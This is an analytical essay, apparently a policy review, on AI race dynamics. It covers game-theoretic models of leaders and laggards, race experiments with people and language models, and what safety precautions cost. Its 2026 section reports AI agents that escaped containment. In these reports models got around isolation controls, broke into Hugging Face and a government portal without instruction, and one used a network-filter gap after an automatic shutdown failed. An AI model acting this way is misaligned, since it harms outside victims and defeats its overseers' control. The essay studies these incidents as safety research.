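Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to show how secrecy can cause harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 missiles, discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The researchers argue that better information might have prevented a dangerous build-up. But ignorance can explain only part of the build-up, because the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it learned the truth.

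In one version of the race, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then controls only part of the total risk and gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer. In another version, states that mind a disaster less cut more corners, and a more careful rival responds by cutting some too.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Armstrong and Emery-Xu both assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops that assumption. A safe win is again worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and has the same role as enmity. But the harm from losing control of a superintelligence is C, which can be much larger than 1.

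Each country can race or pause. A country that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The paper bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses has a safety level of 1 but loses speed. "Pause" is slightly misleading, because one of the two countries always wins, and it can be one that pauses. The choice is closer to the one RAND describes, between taking care and cutting corners, than to a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence.

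If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ (sigma) is uncertainty. This is the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues used, with decisiveness equal to 1/σ. Racing against a country that pauses is worth an extra boost, B = (1 − s)/σ.

A country pauses if C is at least as large as a threshold, which depends on what its rival does.

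| | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| **Laggard** | W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1 |

The formulas for the two countries differ only in one factor, the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice (1 − P or P). Racing helps a country only when it would otherwise lose. That happens more often for the laggard, so it takes a worse catastrophe to make the laggard pause.

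The paper describes four possible outcomes:

- In Safe Harmony, both countries pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, each pauses only if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

For example, let σ and the capability gap both be 0.2. The leader's chance of winning is then 73% if both countries make the same choice, and B is 0.75. The thresholds are as follows.

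| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, W = 1 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Laggard, W = 1 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| Leader, W = 0.7 | −0.34 | 0.19 |
| Laggard, W = 0.7 | 0.80 | 2.24 |

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1). The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because C is above both of the leader's thresholds. The laggard would pause only if C were at least 1.57, so it races, and the result is Subversion.

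The leader and the laggard choose differently because racing improves the laggard's chance of winning by more, at a lower risk of catastrophe. Against a rival that pauses, racing would raise the leader's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points, from 73% to 85%, but create a 13% chance of catastrophe. It raises the laggard's chance by about 17 points, from 27% to 44%, with a catastrophe risk of just under 7%. The laggard's risk is lower because its AI is dangerous only if the laggard wins.

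If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, a country that loses safely still gets 0.3 points. The laggard's threshold drops to 0.80, which is below 1, so it pauses too. The higher payoff for losing changes the laggard's choice, even though the chance of catastrophe from racing and its cost stay the same.

If the two countries are equally capable and W is again 1, each country's threshold for C is 0.76 if its rival pauses and 2.16 if its rival races. So when C is 1, each country pauses only if it expects the other to. With a capability gap of 0.2, a mutual pause is stable only if C is at least 1.57, rather than 0.76. In this example, equals can therefore agree to be careful more easily than a leader and a laggard can.

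The leader's restraint also depends on how much luck matters. If σ falls to 0.1, which doubles decisiveness, the leader's threshold against a racing laggard rises to 1.35. With C at 1, below that threshold, both countries race.

### Waiting for the laggard to catch up

In these models, apart from Stafford and colleagues', countries choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced company is ahead of what safety research can handle. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

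In the "pacing strategy," the laggard races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, and once they are level, they advance together at the pace of safety research. If the leader is too far beyond what safety research can handle, it keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

Whether pacing is stable depends on the danger. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, α how strongly a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β how strongly they shrink as its rival's capability grows. If the risk of disaster is the same however far development goes beyond what safety research can handle, there are two cutoffs.

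- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep pacing each other.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example where the effective risk is 0.9, a leader with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 points if it races from the start and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, although doing so earns it only about 1.5% more.

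Stronger rivalry can make pacing easier to sustain. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because a race that neither side wins becomes less profitable for both. This holds only if each company can see what the other is doing. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival responds, and that lead is worth more when β is high. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing breaks down if progress stays hidden for too long.

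Openness helps here, but it often does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn each other's capabilities and then choose only once, so no team can respond to another's restraint with its own. Even when companies can respond, openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, studies companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, but if detection is faster still, that temptation disappears.

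A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing may also increase the danger for everyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares ways of slowing down in a model of two countries. Some ways lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the global chance of one, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the rival catch up when AI is already very capable. Limits that spread the delay over the whole period avoid this problem.

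### Why the models disagree

The table shows what each model predicts.

| Model | Leader | Laggard | Near-equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are known | Takes more care the further ahead it is | Takes few precautions but loses | Drop almost all precautions |
| Stafford and colleagues | Often waits or deploys cautiously, but may hurry if the laggard is about to gamble | Gambles if it is hostile and capable, and otherwise waits | Less dangerous than a gap if hostility is high, more dangerous if it is moderate |
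| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Takes more care with a large, known lead | Gambles if it knows it is weak but can't see its rival's capability | Cut many precautions if capabilities are known and the race is decisive |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with W = 1, C = 1 and σ = 0.2 | Pauses with a gap of 0.2 | Races | Pause if they trust each other |
| Fudenberg and Koh, when pacing is stable | May wait for the laggard | Races until it catches up | Advance at the speed of safety research |

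The models differ most on near-equals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can always beat an equal rival by being very slightly less safe, so the two undercut each other until almost no safety is left. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country can't make such small cuts, because racing always means accepting a 15% risk. It also considers catastrophe worse than defeat. If C were 0, making catastrophe no worse than losing everything to the rival, equals would race in that model too.

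The disagreement about laggards depends on whether only the most advanced AI is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh assume so, which means a laggard can hurry without adding to the risk until it catches up. Stafford and colleagues assume that a less advanced system can also cause a disaster. Their assumption seems more realistic for cyberattacks, since Kimi K3 could attempt them although it was not the most capable model. For a loss of control over superintelligence, it is more plausible that the danger comes mainly from the most advanced systems.

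All five models treat each country or company as a single actor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists this as a limitation and notes that an American government also has to think about the next election. A president might gain from announcing a breakthrough before the vote even if the country would be better off waiting.

Most of the models also give both sides the same stakes, which leaves out one of the main ways AI's gains may be uneven. This assumption is easy to relax in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because each country's threshold depends only on its own W. In the worked case with C at 1, the leader pauses whatever its W is, while the laggard pauses if its own W is below about 0.78 and races if it is higher. So if the United States believed that the winner would take everything but China expected a decent second place, with a W of 0.7, both would pause. If their beliefs were swapped,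 China would race.

This differs from the result for equally capable countries in the extension of RAND's model, where either country could start a race if it had more at stake. When there is a clear leader, the laggard's payoff gap may matter more. The leader can influence that gap, for example by agreeing to share some discoveries if the laggard doesn't pursue a dangerous technology, as *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes.

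## What people and AI models do in experimental races

The race models discussed so far assume that players weigh every payoff correctly. To see how real players behave, researchers have had people and language models play a simple race game in which each player repeatedly chooses between moving safely and moving fast.

### The race game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) designed the game in *To regulate or not*. Two companies race to complete W steps of development, and each chooses Safe or Unsafe every round. A Safe company pays a small cost and moves one step. An Unsafe company pays nothing and moves s steps, where s is greater than 1. The companies share a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B, which they split if they tie. But a company that chooses Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is p for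 a company that always chooses Unsafe and p/2 for one that does so half the time.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of players who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. They did not look for best replies. If the prize is much larger than the income from the rounds, the outcome depends only on speed and risk.

Two Safe players each earn half the prize over W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. Two Unsafe players finish s times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off being Safe if

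s(1 − p) < 1, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s

An Unsafe player beats a Safe one and takes the whole prize, though, so Safe play needs a higher risk than this to spread. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet either type. In units of B/(2W), a Safe player earns 1 against another Safe player and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player earns 2s(1 − p) and s(1 − p). Safe players do better on average if

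3s(1 − p) < 1, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If Unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players become Safe without any regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they become Unsafe although all of them would earn more by being Safe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Unsafe play earns the most for everyone in the race, and a rule against it would leave them worse off. (That calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race, which would lower the 33% threshold.)

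In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and Safe play usually prevails. Players can even be more careful than is in their own interest. With more than two players, regulation is needed over a wider range of risks, because at least one player is more likely to play Unsafe.

Neither threshold depends on the prize, B. A bigger prize makes winning more tempting, but it also gives the winner more to lose, because a setback destroys the prize. In RAND's model, the shared harm is a fixed amount, so a bigger payoff gap increases only the temptation. RAND's assumption fits a disaster whose damage goes far beyond the winner's profits, while Han and colleagues' assumption fits a product failure that ruins the company responsible.

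*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of the game, in which Safe players can give up some of their own speed to slow down an Unsafe rival (punishment) or speed up a Safe one (reward). Punishment usually reduced Unsafe play more, and it could work even if it slowed the punisher as much as the target. But it could also suppress Unsafe play where the risk was low and speed benefited everyone. Rewards did not have this drawback, so the researchers favour rewards when the level of danger is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

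### People in the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the game as an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company in a technological race against a randomly assigned rival. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more, earning 2.4 units rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. After every round, players saw each other's move, earnings, risk and progress. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds.

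The player who had moved further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they split it. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

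The table shows what a player could expect from sticking to one choice throughout, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 60% and 90%, this is a coordination game in which players do much better if both choose Safe. At 10% there is no dilemma, since two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones.

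However, players could choose again each round, which made cutting corners much more attractive. A player whose rival always chose Safe could choose Unsafe just once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this carried only a 10% chance of a setback and was worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

That may be why the level of risk made so little difference. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured before the race by having them choose between gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

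Even the higher figure at 10% is doubtful. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a participant's next choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the participant would do so were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. Some of this may not be copying, because some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout. When the analysis accounts for that, the estimated effect of a rival's Unsafe move on someone who had just played Safe falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance.

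The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

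The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because people who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. The researchers looked for the effects of position and of the rival's last move only after their original predictions failed. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the theory that players who are behind take more risks.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game. Two were from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic, and most were small, cheap versions. Each model raced only against copies of itself.

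Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share for people was 56%. The table gives rates at each level of risk for the five models with published figures, along with the evolutionary model's prediction at its main setting. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
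|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The theory predicts that Unsafe play will drop sharply between 60% and 90% risk, but neither people nor any of these five models showed that drop. The Gemini models did become more careful as the risk rose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

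GPT-5.4-nano's averages resembled people's, but people responded mainly to their rival's last move, which had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Most models also behaved in a much narrower range of ways than people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, people's races fell into all 11, while Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

The models were also easy to steer. When a sentence about the company executive's attitude to risk was added to the prompt, the rate of Unsafe play differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious description and the boldest. A model may also make a sensible-looking move without keeping track of the game. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

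A broader test, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It gave 15 models 1,535 invented scenarios, each based on a classic game from game theory. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

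Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, not all of which were races, two copies of the same model both cooperated 47% of the time on average. The rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the stag hunts, where mutual cooperation is stable, the average was only 57%.

Wording also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested option about 91% of the time. A government that asked a model for advice on an arms race might therefore get different answers depending on the model and how it described the problem.

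### How much of this applies to states?

The finding that most plausibly applies to governments is that players respond to what they see their rivals do. Copying a rival's last move is also common in other repeated games, and a government has more reason to watch its rival closely than a participant recruited through Prolific does. But participants saw every move immediately and without error. A government often has to guess whether a foreign laboratory has skipped a test, so it could respond to a violation that never happened or miss a real one.

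We can learn very little about states from the exact rates of Unsafe play. Participants were individuals who could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about 20 minutes, and nobody was hurt when they chose Unsafe. Governments decide through committees, face voters or party rivals, and can negotiate with each other. Players were also told to compete for "technological supremacy", which may have encouraged them to hurry.

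The experiment also confined the harm from a setback to the winner, so at the highest level of risk a player could do well by letting an Unsafe rival stay slightly ahead. In a real race to superintelligence, a country that came second could not escape the effects of a loss of control.

Some simulation games have richer scenarios than these experiments but lack their controls. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, players explore possible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, so those lessons can suggest ideas about how players behave but cannot show what causes the behavior.

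None of these studies varied the payoff gap while keeping everything else the same. In the race experiment, the winner always got 100 units and the loser got none of the prize. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful.

The best available evidence on how the payoff gap affects risk-taking comes from other contests. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments in which people often took more risks when the winner received a larger share of the reward. These results support the argument that a larger gap encourages risk-taking, but few of the experiments let risky choices build up over a long race.

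### An experiment on the payoff gap

A direct test could use the same race and keep the total prize at 100 units. Researchers would randomly assign each pair of players to one of three splits: 100 for the winner and nothing for the loser, 75 and 25, or 50 each. The payoff gap would be 100, 50 or 0, but the average prize per player would always be 50, so a difference in behaviour could not come from one group playing for more money.

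Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. Staying Safe throughout would be worth about 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once would be worth about 99 with a gap of 100, 77 with a gap of 50 and 54 with no gap. Players who care only about their own earnings should therefore be tempted to choose Unsafe in the groups with a gap but not in the group without one.

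Gan's model of competing laboratories also predicts a large effect. When the setting for how much depends on winning rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the share of racing rises from about 8% to 95%, the most the model allows.

Half the pairs in each group should face a shared risk, so that a winner's setback also wipes out the loser's earnings. The researchers could then see whether a large gap still leads people to cut corners when losing offers no protection. In some pairs, they could also give a randomly chosen player a head start. This would separate the effect of falling behind from the effect of a player's earlier choices.

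Fernández Domingos and Han had about 100 participants in each of two groups and could only just detect a difference of eight percentage points, so the new experiment, with six or more groups, might need well over a thousand people. Officials with experience of arms control or technology policy would be more informative participants, but much harder to recruit in such numbers.

The case for sharing the gains from AI would be stronger if players chose Unsafe much less often as the gap narrowed. If they mostly kept copying their rivals whatever the gap, governments might achieve more by making their safety work visible to each other.

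## Whether safety slows a country down

The race models assume that careful developers are slower, and in the race experiment this was a rule of the game. Whether it holds for real AI systems depends on the kind of safety work.

The loss from a safety precaution is the difference between what a developer could achieve without it and what the developer achieves with it. This loss has three parts.

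- Delay is the extra time before a system is ready, for example because the developer waits for test results.
- Money and staff are the chips and people that the developer could have used for something else.
- Lost performance is whatever the finished system does worse, or refuses to do, because of the precaution.

A developer can sometimes trade one part for another, for example by spending more on testers to shorten the delay. The total can also be negative when a precaution improves the product, such as one that stops an AI agent from deleting its user's files.

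### When a bigger prize buys more safety

The argument about racing holds only if safety slows a country down enough to matter. If people adopt safer systems faster, a larger payoff gap can make a country more careful.

A small change to RAND's model shows how. As before, a country with a careful rival has a 50% chance of arriving first if it takes care and a 70% chance if it cuts corners. Now suppose that customers distrust an unsafe system, so a country that arrives first with one loses a share b of the payoff gap, G. Taking care costs m in money and saves the country h in expected harm to itself. Then

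gain from taking care = 0.5G − 0.7(1 − b)G + h − m = (0.7b − 0.2)G + h − m

If customers don't care about safety, b is 0 and each extra point of payoff gap makes taking care 0.2 points less attractive, which is RAND's result. But if an unsafe system loses 40% of the prize, each extra point makes taking care 0.08 points more attractive. In that case, with h at 1 and m at 1.5, a country with a payoff gap of 5 would cut corners, while one with a gap of 10 would take care.

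The effect changes direction when b is about 29%, which is 0.2 divided by 0.7. In general, a precaution helps a country win the prize if the share of the prize it protects is larger than the proportion by which it reduces the country's chance of coming first. A quick fix that customers notice could easily meet this condition, while a year of extra testing for a danger they have never heard of probably would not.

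### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies what happens to safety when compute, the processing power that AI developers buy, gets cheaper. Each firm in the model divides its compute between performance and safety. Better performance raises a firm's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the risk of a disaster that hurts every firm.

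performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety is measured as odds, so a value of 9 means the odds are nine to one against the firm causing a disaster. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how effectively extra compute increases safety and performance. The safety tax, θ (theta), measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. It can be zero or negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

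Jensen and colleagues found that if the firms are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when θ is above it.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 1, and each firm responds to lower prices by quadrupling its compute for both performance and safety. Performance doubles, and safety would double too if performance stayed the same. With θ at 0.5, the better performance divides safety by about 1.4, so odds of 9 to 1 still improve to nearly 13 to 1. With θ at 1.5, it divides safety by about 2.8, so the odds worsen to about 6 to 1 even though the firm uses four times as much compute for safety.

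The same cutoff applies to the size of the prize. A firm in this model weighs the price of compute against the value of winning and the cost of a disaster, so halving the price has the same effect as doubling both of the other two. Higher stakes therefore make identical firms safer if the safety tax is low and less safe if it is high. (The paper does not draw this comparison, but it follows from the payoff formula.)

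Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidies for one firm. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised firm can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can increase the danger. These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, so they are not proofs. The result for large subsidies also assumes that a firm sure of winning gains nothing from being even faster.

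The value of θ for today's AI is unknown but probably above zero. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model, Astra, that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that Astra needed stronger safeguards than its earlier models did. This shows that safety becomes more demanding as capability grows, but not whether θ is above the cutoff.

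### What caution cost OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has given some of the few public figures for how much safety measures delay AI development. In August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

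A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes it to a research model that was supposed to be offline but found a gap in a network filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, abandoned the affected training run, and planned a new one.

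The two pauses add up to about 25 days. Chinese models trail American ones by four to nine months, so if every American developer had stopped for 25 days, the United States would have lost 9% to 20% of its lead. That is a real loss, but the United States would still have been ahead of China.

The pauses probably hurt OpenAI more than the United States, because OpenAI's closest rivals are also American. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company described the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost" and wanted shared rules so that cautious laboratories would not be left behind. Because OpenAI wanted rules for its rivals, it had a reason to stress how much its own caution set it back. By December, it was tied with Google for second place on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind Anthropic, so the damage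 was not severe.

OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards, and it acknowledges that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

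Testing can take time without finding every problem. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited use by staff. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and developed new tests.

The best figure for the compute used by safety measures is for monitoring, in which other AI systems check a model's activity for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. Monitoring takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute if the company leaves some work unmonitored.

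A firm that monitors everything it runs and cannot buy more chips can do about 83% as much work as it could without monitoring. In Jensen and colleagues' model, with β at 0.5, this lowers its performance by about 9% and its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 48%. By the rule for precautions above, monitoring would still benefit the firm if it protected just 5% of the prize's value. One serious accident could easily destroy more than 5%.

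Developers reveal much less about how many staff work on safety or how many days they spend testing a model before release.

Lost performance is also hard to measure, but some companies have accepted it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyber tasks, and one of its executives said the company was "deliberately more conservative" about that release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

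In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has therefore at least planned for the possibility that safeguards will put it at a disadvantage.

### What the failures cost

The break-in that led to the first pause happened in July 2026, during a safety test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

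OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then had to check each project before it could resume. In mid-August, many projects involving Astra were still on hold because engineers had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

The break-in also led to a Senate investigation. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order better safeguards. The legal costs are still unknown.

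OpenAI would have avoided at least some of these delays if its test environments had been secure from the start, so it would be a mistake to attribute them all to caution. A fair estimate of what safety costs would compare the money needed to build secure environments early with the money spent on hurried repairs and lawsuits. OpenAI has not published what building them early would have cost. Before July, it monitored the work it considered riskiest but not every run in which a model used tools. With hindsight, wider monitoring looks well worth the cost, although the company could not have known which gap its agents would find.

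Lawsuits give a company a selfish reason to prevent harm to others, but they work best within one country. TechSpot also reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and that the authorities did not learn of it until September. A foreign victim that learns of an incident three months late, if at all, has much less leverage over the company. A government concerned with its position against China has even less reason to consider such harm, unless the victim is an ally it wants to keep.

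### Can a careful country win later?

Brian Jackson of RAND argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that managing risk well is a competitive advantage. He describes the race to develop advanced AI as a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries use it. The winner of the sprint collects benefits year by year, and accidents, misuse and social disruption reduce them.

Jackson expects accidents to be common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. If accidents are common, the country that copes best with them could overtake the country that had the technology first. In his illustration, a country that starts later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually moves ahead.

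The size of those costs matters a great deal. Suppose AI brings each country 100 points of benefits a year and causes 90 points of damage. The winner of the sprint keeps 10 points a year. The runner-up has 5% less damage, or 85.5 points, so it keeps 14.5. Even if it starts seven months late, it catches up in less than two years. But if the damage is only 10 points a year, the winner keeps 90 and the runner-up 90.5, and catching up takes more than a century. (These numbers are invented, as Jackson's illustration has no specific figures for benefits.)

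Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if AI accidents wipe out most of the benefits. It also assumes that both countries benefit equally once they have the technology. If an early lead compounds, as it does in half of Sytsma's simulations, saving a few points on accidents would make little difference.

The runner-up may have other advantages, such as learning from the winner's mistakes and having smaller development costs to recover. These would narrow the payoff gap between first and second place, giving countries less reason to rush.

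A more basic problem is that resilience differs from safe development. Jackson mainly considers how a country deploys AI, contains accidents and recovers from them. Power companies can install backup systems, and hospitals can practise working without AI, while laboratories keep developing AI as fast as they can. A government could therefore follow Jackson's advice and still let its developers cut corners on safety.

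Resilience could even encourage countries to cut corners. In RAND's model, with a temptation of 1.2, an expected harm of 1.5 deters a country from cutting corners if its rival is careful. If better emergency planning reduced the expected harm to that country to 1, it would do better to cut corners, even though its rival would still suffer 1.5.

### The disasters nobody pays to prevent

Jackson's argument works for frequent accidents that mostly harm the country that has them, but it works badly for rare disasters that hurt everyone. Suppose a country loses 1 point by taking a precaution that removes a 1% chance of a disaster in which two countries would each lose 60 points. The precaution saves that country only 0.6 points on average, so the country does not take it, although it would save the two countries 1.2 points together.

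The precaution wouldn't improve the country's relative position either, because it protects its rival just as much. Jackson concedes that relative advantage "might seem misplaced" as a reason for managing risk if humanity's survival is at stake.

Customers can't easily reward this kind of safety. If a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. Its record would then look the same as a careful competitor's. By contrast, a customer whose agent deletes a database finds out the same day and can switch to another supplier.

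### Which safety work a race would squeeze

A larger payoff gap should therefore change which kinds of safety work countries and companies fund, as well as how much they spend. The table applies the reasoning above to seven kinds of work. The last column is a prediction, since no study has measured these effects directly.

| Safety work | Main cost | Who benefits most | Likely effect of a larger payoff gap |
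|---|---|---|---|
| Making products reliable | Money and some delay | The builder and its customers | More spending |
| Protecting models from theft | Money and slower research | The builder | More spending |
| Preparing to recover from accidents at home | Money | The country that pays | Little change, or more spending |
| Monitoring models during training | Compute | The builder and possible victims | Little change while it is cheap |
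| Removing dangerous abilities | Lost performance | Possible victims anywhere | Less spending |
| Long tests and pauses | Delay | Everyone | Less spending |
| Preventing rare global disasters | Staff, compute and delay | Everyone | Less spending |

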